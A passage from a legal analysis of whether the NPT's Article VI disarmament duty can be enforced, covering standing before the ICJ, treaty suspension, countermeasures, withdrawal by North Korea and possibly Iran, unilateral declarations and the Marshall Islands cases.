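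| How the state owes the duty | Example | Who may bring a claim | Who may suspend the treaty alone after a material breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| To one other state | Protecting an embassy | That state, as the injured state (Article 42) | A party that the breach specially affects, but only towards the state in breach |
| Interdependently | Disarmament among rivals | Every party, as an injured state (Article 42) | Every party, towards all the others |
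| To all parties together | Prosecuting or extraditing torturers | Every party, in the common interest (Article 48) | A party that the breach specially affects, but only towards the state in breach |

The categories overlap. The Commission gives nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties as an example of both interdependent duties and duties that protect a common interest.

The NPT also combines structures. The non-nuclear states' promise not to acquire weapons is close to interdependent, because each state renounced the bomb partly on the understanding that its neighbours would too. If one of them builds a weapon in secret, the others' position changes radically. The disarmament promise in Article VI is less interdependent. The five nuclear-weapon states already had their arsenals when the others joined, so a failure to negotiate mostly leaves the non-nuclear states' position unchanged.

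A promise can be a reason for signing a treaty without being a condition of complying with it, so supporters of the broad reading of Article VI would need to show more than that the non-nuclear states would never have joined without it. Nearly all of those states have kept their side for decades, including many that believe the five nuclear-weapon states are in breach, which suggests that their compliance doesn't depend on disarmament. The Commission also wanted to keep the interdependent category narrow and wrote that not every breach of such a treaty would qualify. A nuclear-weapon state that multiplied its arsenal and refused all talks would come closer to qualifying than one that merely let negotiations lapse.

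Article VI is easier to describe as a duty owed to all the parties together. Every party has the duty and would benefit from its performance, and in 1996 the ICJ called disarmament an objective of vital importance to the whole international community.

### Suing for the common interest

The ICJ did not always allow states to sue over duties of this kind. In 1966, on its President's casting vote, it rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claims over South West Africa, because neither had a legal right or interest of its own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The Commission describes Article 48 as a "deliberate departure" from that decision. Article 48 lets any member of a group of states invoke a duty that another member owes to the group, if the duty protects a collective interest.

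The Court adopted the same idea in 2012, in Belgium's case against Senegal. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, had lived in Senegal since he fell from power in 1990, and Belgium wanted Senegal either to try him for torture or to extradite him. Belgium claimed a special interest in the case, but also argued that it could sue simply as a party to the Convention against Torture. According to the headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to prosecute or extradite* (2012), the Court accepted the second argument because Senegal owed its duties to all the parties, so any of them could ask the Court to end an alleged breach.

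Two judges voted against admitting the claim. One was Serge Sur, whom Senegal had appointed for the case. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur*, he denied that there was any obligation *erga omnes partes* on which Belgium could base its application.

The Court went further in 2022, in The Gambia's case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention. Myanmar argued that the specially affected state was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. Bangladesh could not have sued because of its reservation to the convention's court clause, and Myanmar said that The Gambia should not be able to sue in its place. The Court rejected this by fifteen votes to one, holding that The Gambia needed no special interest and that Bangladesh's reservation did not affect The Gambia's rights. The dissenter, Xue Hanqin of China, had also voted against admitting Belgium's claim.

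On this reasoning, any party to the NPT could probably complain of a breach of Article VI, even if it had not suffered from nuclear tests. The Commission counts regional security among the collective interests that a treaty may protect. A nuclear-weapon state would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that the two conventions protect individuals, for whom no state might otherwise speak, whereas disarmament protects states that can speak for themselves.

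However, a state's right to complain of a breach does not give any court jurisdiction over the complaint. Belgium and The Gambia each relied on a compromissory clause, a treaty provision that lets parties take disputes to the ICJ, and the NPT has none. In the East Timor case of 1995, the ICJ said that it needs a state's consent to jurisdiction even when the duty at issue is owed to the entire world.

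A state suing under Article 48 also has fewer remedies than an injured state. It may demand that the breach stop and that the offender give assurances against repeating it, but it may claim reparation only for the benefit of the injured state or the treaty's other beneficiaries. The Commission illustrates the difference with the 1923 case of the *Wimbledon*, a steamship that Germany had turned away from the Kiel Canal. France, whose national bore the loss, won damages. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration.

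That limit would matter little to an Article VI claimant, since nobody can calculate damages for negotiations that did not happen. The Marshall Islands asked only for declarations and an order to comply.

The Commission points out that when a state owes a continuing duty to a larger group, one injured state may not be able to release it from that duty. A common-interest duty therefore helps the non-nuclear states as a group, because a nuclear-weapon state could persuade the Marshall Islands to drop a claim and still owe the same duty to everyone else. Nauru, by contrast, was free to accept the settlement Australia agreed to pay to end Nauru's case over phosphate mining.

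### Suspending the treaty

A non-nuclear state with no court to hear its claim might prefer to stop performing its own obligations. The general rule is in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* (Simma, 2011) reproduces in full. A party may respond to a "material breach", which is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

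If one party to a multilateral treaty breaches it, the others may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. If the breach radically changes every party's position regarding further performance, any of the others may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. For this last case, the International Law Commission's commentary says that a state may "terminate or suspend" the treaty, but Article 60 mentions only suspension.

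The NPT is older than the Vienna Convention, so Article 60 can apply to it only as customary law. As Simma recounts, the ICJ said in 1971 that the article could in many respects be considered a codification of existing custom. The Court said this in its advisory opinion on Namibia, in which it upheld the UN General Assembly's decision to end South Africa's mandate there because of material breaches.

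Hungary was less successful in 1997, when it tried to justify having terminated a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. The Court found that Hungary had terminated the treaty before the main breach it complained of, the diversion of the river, and that Hungary's own earlier breach had helped to bring about that diversion. A state that wants to rely on Article 60 must therefore wait until the other side has committed the breach, and generally must not have helped to cause it by breaching the treaty first.

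Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty because of a breach must notify the other parties and, unless the matter is especially urgent, wait three months for objections. If any party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement.

On the public evidence, a non-nuclear state would find it difficult to prove a breach of Article VI. If it did, it could plausibly call the breach material, since the preamble of the NPT makes disarmament one of the treaty's aims. But none of the responses allowed by Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would help it much.

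Unanimity would require the agreement of every party except those in breach. If all five nuclear-weapon states were in breach, the NATO members and other allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence would still have to agree.

The Marshall Islands has a weak claim to be specially affected because of the nuclear tests on its territory. Those tests ended a decade before the treaty opened for signature, and a failure to negotiate affects the country in much the same way as it affects others. Even if the claim succeeded, the Marshall Islands could suspend the treaty only between itself and the state in breach. It would still owe its other treaty partners the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and acquiring them at all would break that promise.

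Only the rule for breaches that radically change every party's position would let a state suspend the promise towards everyone, and that rule applies only if Article VI is interdependent. A state trying to free itself from the NPT would therefore have to show that Article VI is interdependent, which is the classification that fits it least well.

### The plea that the other side broke its promise first

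Contract law offers a simpler argument. A buyer can usually withhold payment until the seller delivers, a defence lawyers call the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, or exception of the unperformed contract. Grotius applied it to treaties in 1625, and in 1937 Dionisio Anzilotti, an Italian judge of the Permanent Court, thought it so just that international law must recognise it too. The defence would appeal to a government because it could stop performing without proving a material breach or giving notice.

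Greece tried the plea in the case that its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, brought in 2008. The two countries disagreed over the name Macedonia. In an interim accord of 1995, Greece had promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", but it did object at the NATO summit in Bucharest in April 2008.

Greece denied that it had broken the accord. It argued that even if it had, its neighbour had broken it first, and that this excused Greece's objection under the *exceptio*, under Article 60 and as a countermeasure. Greece's agent, Maria Telalian, called the accord an exchange of commitments in a pleading published by the International Court of Justice (2011), and complained that the other side wanted the judges to examine Greece's promise in isolation.

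The judges did examine the other side's promises. According to the International Court of Justice's *5 December 2011 Judgment* (2011), Greece had complained about history textbooks, billboards showing an altered Greek flag, the renaming of Skopje's airport and the use of a symbol that the accord prohibited. The Court found only one breach, an army regiment's use of the symbol in 2004, which ended that year after Greece raised the matter.

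That finding defeated all three defences. The breach was too minor to be material, and Greece could not show that its objection in 2008 was a response to a breach that had ended four years earlier. The objection could not be a countermeasure either, because there was no longer any conduct to stop. The Court held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise, and it considered a declaration to that effect a sufficient remedy.

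The Court did not say whether the *exceptio* still exists in international law, because Greece had not met the conditions that it had itself proposed for the plea. Bruno Simma, the German judge, thought that this was a missed opportunity. He agreed with the result but wanted the Court to say that Article 60 had replaced the plea entirely. The Vienna Convention allows states to suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or under the Convention's rules, and he saw no point in requiring notice for serious breaches while letting states respond freely to trivial ones. (In 1970 he had argued for keeping the plea for minor breaches.)

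Simma's practical argument matters more for arms control. In national law, a seller who thinks the buyer is withholding payment unfairly can go to court, but states often cannot. A government that wants to escape a treaty for other reasons can therefore search the record for an old breach and cite it as the justification. Simma believed Greece had done something similar. He was convinced that nobody responsible in Athens had regarded the NATO objection as a response to a breach until lawyers had to defend it.

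The International Law Commission was less categorical. Its rapporteur on state responsibility, James Crawford, proposed an article based on the plea of non-performance, but the Commission dropped it. The Commission still described the plea as a feature of certain mutual obligations, so the plea may remain available under treaties in which each side performs in exchange for the other's performance.

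Even if the defence survives, it does not suit the NPT. Crawford's draft would have excused a state only if the other side's breach had "prevented" it from performing. The nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm does not prevent other states from keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear state would also have to show that it had stopped performing because of that failure. A government that had complained about Article VI for decades while complying with Article II would struggle to explain what had changed.

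### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. It leaves the treaty in force. For instance, if one state breaches a treaty by denying landing rights to another state's airline, the second state might suspend the first state's landing rights until the breach ends.

Under the Commission's articles, the injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible, and it must aim to secure compliance. A state that misjudges the law is itself in breach, which is a serious risk with Article VI because governments have disputed its meaning for decades.

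These conditions rule out acquiring a nuclear weapon as a countermeasure against the United States or Russia, which is the response a non-nuclear state would most obviously threaten. The state owes its promise not to acquire one to the other parties as well, and the International Law Commission states that a countermeasure does not excuse a breach towards a third state. Scientists who had built a working bomb would also still know how to do it if the five later opened negotiations. A state that shut out international inspectors would face a similar objection, because it made its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which has not broken Article VI.

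A lawful countermeasure would have to suspend an obligation that the state owed to the nuclear-weapon state alone. A uranium exporter might stop deliveries under a bilateral supply treaty, or a host country might suspend an agreement on military overflights. States may also respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary cooperation. They can do this without proving any breach.

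It is also uncertain who may take countermeasures. An injured state may, so every NPT party could if Article VI were interdependent. If the five nuclear-weapon states instead owe the duty to all parties in the common interest, most complainants would fall under Article 48, and the Commission did not decide whether such states may take countermeasures. It found state practice on the question limited and controversial. Its examples include an American trade ban on Uganda in 1978 over atrocities, the suspension by Western governments of Polish and Soviet landing rights after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, and European trade sanctions against Argentina in 1982 over the Falkland Islands.

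In those cases, governments with large markets applied the pressure. Most non-nuclear states have much less to withhold from a nuclear power, and a government that depends on American aid or Chinese trade would probably lose more than it gained.

### Germany's claim of release, 1933 to 1935

Germany made the best-known argument that a disarmed state is free to rearm because others kept their weapons. Part V of the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks, submarines and military aircraft. In the opening words of Part V, Germany undertook to observe these limits to make possible "the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". In June 1919 the Allies had told the German delegation that German disarmament was also a first step towards a general reduction of armaments.

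The general reduction never happened. The League of Nations opened a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 1932, and that December Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted that Germany should have equal rights in a system that provided security for all. The states could not agree on when the other powers would disarm or how far Germany could rearm in the meantime. Hitler's government left the conference in October 1933 and announced that it would leave the League. In a proclamation on 16 March 1935, it blamed the other powers for failing to disarm and reintroduced conscription for an army of 36 divisions.

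The argument had some basis in the text, but Part V stated a purpose and did not make German compliance conditional on anyone else's. The Allies' commitment was in Article 8 of the League's Covenant, in which members recognised that peace required them to reduce their armaments to the lowest level consistent with national safety. The League Council was to draw up plans for governments to consider. Article 8 was vaguer than Article VI of the NPT.

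Germany's case was also weaker because it had been evading Part V since the 1920s, partly by training military pilots in the Soviet Union. The failure of the Geneva conference therefore cannot explain all of its rearmament. Under the standard the ICJ applied to Greece, Germany would have had to show that it was actually responding to the Allies' breach.

No court ruled on any of this. Versailles allowed states to take disputes about the Kiel Canal to an international court, which is how the *Wimbledon* case arose, but it provided no such route for Part V. The League could investigate German armaments but had no matching power over Allied ones.

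The League Council condemned Germany in April 1935, with Denmark abstaining. It declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties, and noted that Germany had acted while Britain and France were offering talks on general arms limitation. It did not decide whether the Allies had broken a promise. Two months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% the size of Britain's, well beyond the Versailles limits.

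Versailles is an imperfect precedent for the NPT, because the victors imposed it on Germany, whereas states joined the NPT freely and may leave it. Versailles still shows how a government can exploit an unfulfilled promise even without a good legal claim. By the 1930s many people in Britain thought the disarmament terms were unfair to Germany, which made it harder for the British government to insist on them.

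### Leaving under Article X

A party to the NPT can leave even if no other party has breached it. Article X requires only three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject matter, that led the party to withdraw, and no judge reviews that decision.

A non-nuclear state could cite the failure to disarm as its reason for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it would be odd to call a situation that has lasted since 1970 an "extraordinary event", as the treaty requires. The end of all limits on the American and Russian arsenals in 2026 would fit that term better. Until the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states could also apply pressure collectively, because a majority of parties had to agree to extend it. Since then, each has been able to threaten only its own withdrawal.

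Withdrawal is a poorly targeted sanction. It ends the departing state's promise to its neighbours as well as to the five nuclear-weapon states, and the neighbours have the most to fear if that state builds nuclear weapons. The departing state also loses its claim to civilian nuclear cooperation under the treaty and can expect scrutiny from the Security Council. It remains responsible for any breaches it committed while it was a party.

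North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did so twice. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the IAEA's demand to inspect two undeclared sites. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended it after talks with the United States. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing with immediate effect, saying that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed.

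North Korea did not base either of its announcements of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, although people sometimes cite it as a state that left for that reason. In 2003 it accused the United States of threatening it with a pre-emptive nuclear attack and of abandoning a 1994 bilateral deal, and accused the IAEA of serving American policy. It also said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons, which it would not have needed to say if it believed the others' failure had released it from its Article II obligation not to make them.

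The validity of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in dispute. North Korea treated its 1993 notice as one it could suspend and later resume without restarting the notice period. Its critics reply that a suspended notice lapses, so it owed a new three-month period, and that it was already violating its safeguards agreement when it gave notice. The timing objection matters less now because far more than three months have passed since January 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, an account of the May 2026 review conference, reports that other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. If they are right, each of North Korea's six nuclear tests broke Article II.

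Iran may be the next state to give notice of withdrawal from the NPT. The United States, a party to the treaty, and Israel, a non-party, bombed Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards in 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By late October there were ten such proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which cites Al Jazeera. In November a senior member of parliament, whom Press TV named as Qashqavi, questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks and called withdrawal a serious national demand.

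The government had not adopted that position by late November. Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the parliament's national security committee, said that deputies were ready to pass a law urgently, but only after a "state-level decision" to withdraw, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said there had been no such decision and that Iran was meeting its obligations for as long as it remained a party (Vesti Kavkaza, in Russian). Other governments dispute that Iran was meeting its obligations, and a draft document at the May conference expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and called on Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA.

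Baghaei's statement matters legally even if Iran is not complying. In May, Iran accused three nuclear-weapon states of violating the treaty. If Iran thought that violation had released it from its own obligations, it could have said so. Instead it accepts that its duties continue until it leaves the treaty.

The attacks would also give Iran a weaker argument under Article 60 than under Article X. The NPT does not mention attacks on nuclear sites, so under Article 60 Iran would have to show that the United States had violated a provision of the NPT and not only the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Under Article X, Iran could present the bombing of its safeguarded sites as an extraordinary event much more easily than it could present five decades without nuclear disarmament as one.

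## Whether some promises are too political for a court

A state that goes to court over a broken promise, or suspends a treaty in response, has to show that the promise created a legal duty. Governments accused of breaking disarmament pledges often reply that the matter is political. They may mean that nobody intended the promise to bind, so there was no duty to breach. Or they may accept that they are bound but say that the subject, such as nuclear strategy, is unsuitable for judges to decide.

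### Promises made without a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the ICJ held that Bahrain and Qatar had made a treaty when their foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in December 1990, although the Bahraini minister insisted he had never intended to make one. The minutes listed commitments the two governments had accepted, and the Court gave the text more weight than the minister's later account of it.

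Governments can avoid this result by choosing their words. In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states declared in the Helsinki Final Act that it was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. Most voluntary commitments that governments have made on AI are also political.

In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered a promise of free elections that Nicaragua's government had given to the Organization of American States in 1979. The US Congress had accused the government of breaking this and other commitments. The Court found no instrument with legal force behind the promise and regarded it as an essentially political pledge.

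Three promises that nuclear-weapon states have made outside the NPT are harder to classify.

| Promise | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States will respect Ukraine's borders and not attack it | A signed text that no parliament had to ratify |
| Security assurances, 1995 | The five will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT parties, with exceptions for all but China | Five national declarations, which the Security Council noted in resolution 984 |
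| "Unequivocal undertaking", 2000 | The five will accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals | One of thirteen practical steps in a review conference document |

The undertaking of 2000 has the strongest wording but probably the weakest legal status. It sets no deadline, and the same list called for strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002. That withdrawal would have been a breach if every step on the list had been a legal duty, but the governments that objected to it mostly called it bad policy. The undertaking also describes disarmament as the parties' existing commitment under Article VI, which is another reason to treat it as evidence of what that article means.

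The security assurances are more specific. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States made an exception for any non-nuclear state that attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state. Non-nuclear states have asked for legally binding assurances for decades, which suggests that they do not think they have them. Some do, because nuclear powers have ratified protocols to the treaties banning nuclear weapons from Latin America (Tlatelolco) and the South Pacific (Rarotonga), promising not to use the weapons against the treaties' members. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice noted that certain nuclear-weapon states had attached reservations to those protocols and to the 1995 declarations. A government that writes exceptions into a declaration evidently expects others to hold it to the wording, though perhaps only in diplomacy.

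Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum when it joined the NPT and agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic warheads the Soviet Union had left on its territory. Parts of the text resemble a treaty. It took effect on signature, and in one paragraph the three powers reaffirm their "obligation" not to use force. The English title uses the word "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles use a word that also means "guarantees". Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea. In 2013, however, during a dispute with Belarus over its parallel memorandum, American diplomats had said that document was not legally binding.

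The disagreement over whether the Budapest Memorandum is binding has made limited practical difference. The UN Charter already prohibited Russia from seizing Crimea and from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022, so Russia broke the law whatever the memorandum's status. Even if the memorandum were binding, Ukraine could not have sued under it, because it has no compromissory clause giving a court jurisdiction over disputes. Ukraine instead sued Russia under conventions on terrorist financing, racial discrimination and genocide, which have such clauses.

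### How France bound itself at a press conference

A government can also create a legal duty through a unilateral statement. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and France refused to take part in the case. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground testing once that summer's series ended. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing repeated this at a press conference in July, and his defence and foreign ministers made similar statements in the following months.

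In December 1974 the ICJ held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France to stop testing in the atmosphere. It reasoned that a state can bind itself by a public declaration, even a spoken one, if it intends to. The declaration binds the state even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. Judges should read such declarations narrowly, because a binding declaration limits the state's freedom, but other states may rely on them in good faith. The French statements did not mention a legal obligation, but the Court inferred that France intended to be bound from what the statements said and from how the head of state and his ministers had made them, publicly and to the whole world.

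The ruling helped France as well as restraining it. Since France was now bound to stop, the Court said the case no longer had any object and never decided whether the tests had been lawful. France was also bound only by what it had said. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, and the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned tests in the atmosphere.

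Later judges have applied the doctrine cautiously. The president of Mali once told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its border with Burkina Faso even if the line ran through his capital. In 1986 a chamber of the Court held that this did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have signed an agreement if they had wanted one. In 2006 the full Court found that a Rwandan minister's promise to withdraw his country's reservations to human rights treaties "shortly" was too vague to create a duty.

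By these standards the security assurances of 1995 have a reasonable claim to be binding, since each government declared publicly and specifically what it would not do, and to whom. The undertaking of 2000 has a much weaker claim, because it was negotiated among nearly two hundred states that could have written a treaty instead, and it is even less definite about timing than the Rwandan minister's statement. In either case, a claimant would need the respondent's consent to jurisdiction. Australia and New Zealand could sue only because France had not yet withdrawn its consent.

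### The case against judging disarmament

A nuclear-weapon state that has ratified the NPT can argue only that disarmament is unsuitable for judges to decide, not that Article VI was never meant to bind. Such arguments predate the ICJ. Judge Oda, who cast the only vote against giving the 1996 opinion, traced their history in his dissent in Nicaragua's case, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* (1986). He wrote that delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 considered making arbitration compulsory for legal disputes, except those that affected a state's "vital interests, the independence or the honor" or the interests of other states. They also listed subjects on which no state could invoke the exception, such as weights and measures, collisions at sea and the wages of deceased seamen, but the conference did not adopt even this limited commitment.

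Governments used similar language in 1994, when the General Assembly debated whether to ask for the advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* (1996) quotes Russia's statement that the use of nuclear weapons was "above all a political, not a legal problem". France called the question purely political, and Australia thought it lay beyond any definable field of judicial inquiry.

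The argument that some promises are too political for a court has five premises: national survival is at stake; the law contains no standard by which to judge; many states have to act together, so judging one of them is pointless or unfair; judges lack the facts; and the losing state would ignore the ruling.

The classic reply comes from Hersch Lauterpacht, a British international lawyer who later joined the ICJ. In *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), he argued that every dispute between states is political, because states are political bodies, but can still be decided by law. If no rule supports the claimant, the claim fails. He concluded that a dispute is unfit for a court only because a state is unwilling to have it decided by law.

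The International Court of Justice has agreed with Lauterpacht on the general principle. In 1996 it said that political aspects do not deprive a question of its legal character, and that neither the motives behind a request nor the political implications of an answer affect its jurisdiction to answer. It quoted its earlier remark that legal advice may be "particularly necessary" when political considerations are prominent. The premises should still be assessed separately, because a court may accept that a question is legal and yet be unable to answer it.

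### Survival and the missing standard

The 1996 opinion itself is the best support for the premise about survival. The judges insisted that the question was legal. But after citing every state's right to survive and the long-standing policy of deterrence, they left open whether using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence would be lawful. Judge Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone thought the Court had failed in its basic function. In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1996), he wrote that a court of law and "guardian of legality" should be able to decide the matter.

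But the Court had no comparable doubt about the duty to negotiate disarmament. A government keeps its arsenal while it negotiates, so an order to negotiate does not threaten its survival. The premise would be much stronger if a court ordered a government to dismantle warheads by a fixed date.

In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the United States justified its actions as the collective self-defence of El Salvador. The Court reasoned that it could decide whether an armed attack on El Salvador had occurred, and whether the American response was legally appropriate, without assessing military strategy. As quoted in Oda's dissent, it held that it "has competence, and is equipped, to determine" these issues. However, it limited this finding to the circumstances of the case and noted that the United States had not denied that the dispute was a legal one. The judgment therefore rejects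 a general ban on security cases but does not establish that every such case is suitable for a court.

The Court also ruled on the security exception in a 1956 commercial treaty between Nicaragua and the United States, which allowed each party to take measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The Court held that judges decide what is necessary, because the clause did not refer to what the state itself considers necessary. It then found that the mining of Nicaraguan ports and the American trade embargo did not qualify.

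Oda accepted part of this. He thought the wider quarrel over the use of force was not a "legal dispute" of the kind covered by the optional clause. Even if it was, he believed the Court would have been prudent to leave alone a case "so highly charged" with the political relations of many states. Yet he voted to find that the mining had broken the 1956 treaty, since that treaty had a compromissory clause. His doubts therefore apply more strongly to broad claims under customary law than to a specific treaty whose parties have agreed to go to court.

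The Court said in 1996 that its task was to identify, interpret and apply the existing rules, and that this was not legislating. It conceded that judges who state the law must "specify its scope and sometimes note its general trend". Oda objected that the Assembly wanted the judges to endorse what it already regarded as a "legal axiom", and he wrote that their answers cast doubt on the Court's credibility. His criticism has less force against a claim under Article VI, because the claimant would be relying on a ratified text and judges have tests for good faith in negotiations that date from 1931. Those tests are loose and states seldom fail them, but they still give a court a legal standard to apply.

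Lauterpacht recognised a drawback to his answer to missing rules. If a claimant loses whenever no rule supports the claim, the law protects whoever benefits from the existing situation. He thought the remedy was to change the law by agreement, but here that agreement is the disarmament treaty that nobody will negotiate, so the remedy doesn't help the non-nuclear states.

### Absent states and missing facts

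Disarmament requires many states to act. The International Court of Justice wrote in 1996 that any realistic search for disarmament "necessitates the co-operation of all States", and treated this as a reason for every state to negotiate. Governments that resist being judged by a court use the same fact to argue that no state can be tried alone.

The United States tried a version of that argument against Nicaragua, saying that Honduras, El Salvador and Costa Rica were indispensable parties. The International Court of Justice replied in 1984 that it had no rule requiring their presence. A reservation in the American consent to jurisdiction was a bigger obstacle, because it excluded disputes "arising under a multilateral treaty" unless every party affected by the decision joined the case. *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the Court's summary of the judgment, records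 that the judges decided by eleven votes to four that they had to respect this reservation. They then set aside the UN Charter and applied customary rules with much the same content.

Oda regarded this as a way around the limits of American consent. He argued that a reservation defines which disputes a state will submit, and that a dispute arising under a treaty still arises under it even if lawyers can also describe it in terms of customary law. He had a point. A claimant cannot avoid the British nuclear reservation of 2017 in this way, by pleading customary law instead of the NPT.

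The objection about facts is more serious, because nuclear strategy depends on secrets. The Court gave two answers in 1996 that are hard to reconcile. At the start it said it would not need to write "scenarios" or study types of nuclear weapons, since it would simply apply the legal rules. Towards the end it said no state had specified when a limited nuclear strike would be justified or shown that such a strike would not escalate, and it gave "the elements of fact at its disposal" as one reason for not reaching a conclusion. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* maintained that the facts did permit an answer one way or the other.

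In a contentious case, judges can deal with gaps in the evidence by deciding who has to prove what. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case before the merits stage, so the Court had to rely on Nicaraguan witnesses, American officials' public statements and press reports. It found the United States responsible for laying the mines, but not for all the acts of the contra rebels, because the evidence did not show enough American control over them. Oda still thought the Court had incomplete facts. The contents list of his dissent includes insufficient means of fact-finding, an application that reflected only one side and the absence of the United States.

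Secrecy is a problem even when the respondent appears. In its first case, over British warships that struck mines in Albania's Corfu Channel in 1946, the Court asked to see British naval orders. The United Kingdom withheld them on grounds of naval secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. An Article VI claimant that asked for a government's negotiating instructions could expect a similar result. It would do better to rely on public refusals and votes, though the judgment would probably cover fewer complaints than the claimant hoped.

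### Whether a ruling would change anything

Britain objected that a judgment for the Marshall Islands would have no practical consequence. Bhandari records that it relied on a 1963 case about Northern Cameroons, in which the ICJ said that it must be able to give a judgment "capable of effective application". Cameroon had accused Britain of mismanaging that territory under a UN trusteeship, and wanted only a declaration to that effect. By the time the Court ruled, the territory had voted to join Nigeria and the General Assembly had ended the trusteeship. The Court declined to decide whether Britain had broken the trusteeship agreement, which no longer existed.

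The precedent does not fit the NPT well because the treaty is still in force, and the Court said in the 1963 judgment that a declaration interpreting such a treaty has continuing applicability. If the Court declared that the United Kingdom had to accept serious invitations to negotiate, the British government would know how the law required it to respond to the next one.

Another version of the objection is that the losing state would disobey the judgment. The Permanent Court rejected that reasoning in 1928, when it said that it neither could nor should consider the possibility that a state would not comply. Otherwise, a government could avoid being judged by making clear in advance that it would ignore the judgment. Oda was concerned about the Court itself. He thought that the political character of Nicaragua's case explained much of the vigour with which the United States first challenged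 and then defied the Court's jurisdiction, and a court that loses such confrontations may find fewer states willing to accept its jurisdiction.

Other states worried in 1996 that an opinion would disrupt disarmament talks. Malaysia had told the Assembly that an opinion could not replace disarmament initiatives but could supply "the legal and moral parameters" for them. The Court said it had heard opposite predictions about an opinion's effect on the talks and had no evident criteria for preferring one to the other. That is a fair description of the evidence, and thirty years later neither prediction has clearly come true.

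### The Marshall Islands in an American court

American courts have been much more receptive to the idea that some subjects belong to politicians. In April 2014, on the same day it applied to the ICJ, the Marshall Islands sued the United States in a federal court in California. It cited the 67 nuclear weapons that the United States had detonated on Marshallese territory. It asked the court to declare that the United States was breaching Article VI and to order it to comply within a year, "including by calling for and convening negotiations" on disarmament.

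The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2015, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2017. McKeown (2017), writing for the three-judge panel in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*, gave three overlapping reasons.

The judges' main reason was that Article VI is not self-executing, so American courts cannot apply it directly. The US Constitution makes treaties the supreme law of the land, but American judges enforce a treaty provision only if it is addressed to them. Article VI requires future negotiations, which only the president can conduct, and a future treaty, which would need the Senate's consent. The judges also found the language of Article VI too vague to apply. The Marshall Islands pointed out that courts regularly decide whether employers and unions have bargained in good faith. McKeown answered that a judge would also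 have to decide which measures are "effective", what counts as the "cessation" of an arms race and what "an early date" means.

The appeal judges also took the Senate's debate on the treaty as evidence that it had not expected lawsuits. In 1969 Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, told colleagues that "nobody is going to be able to enforce" the treaty against the United States. When another senator asked whether he would treat it as a scrap of paper in a crisis, Fulbright conceded that he would. The judges added that his dismissive view of the treaty was wrong under the Constitution.

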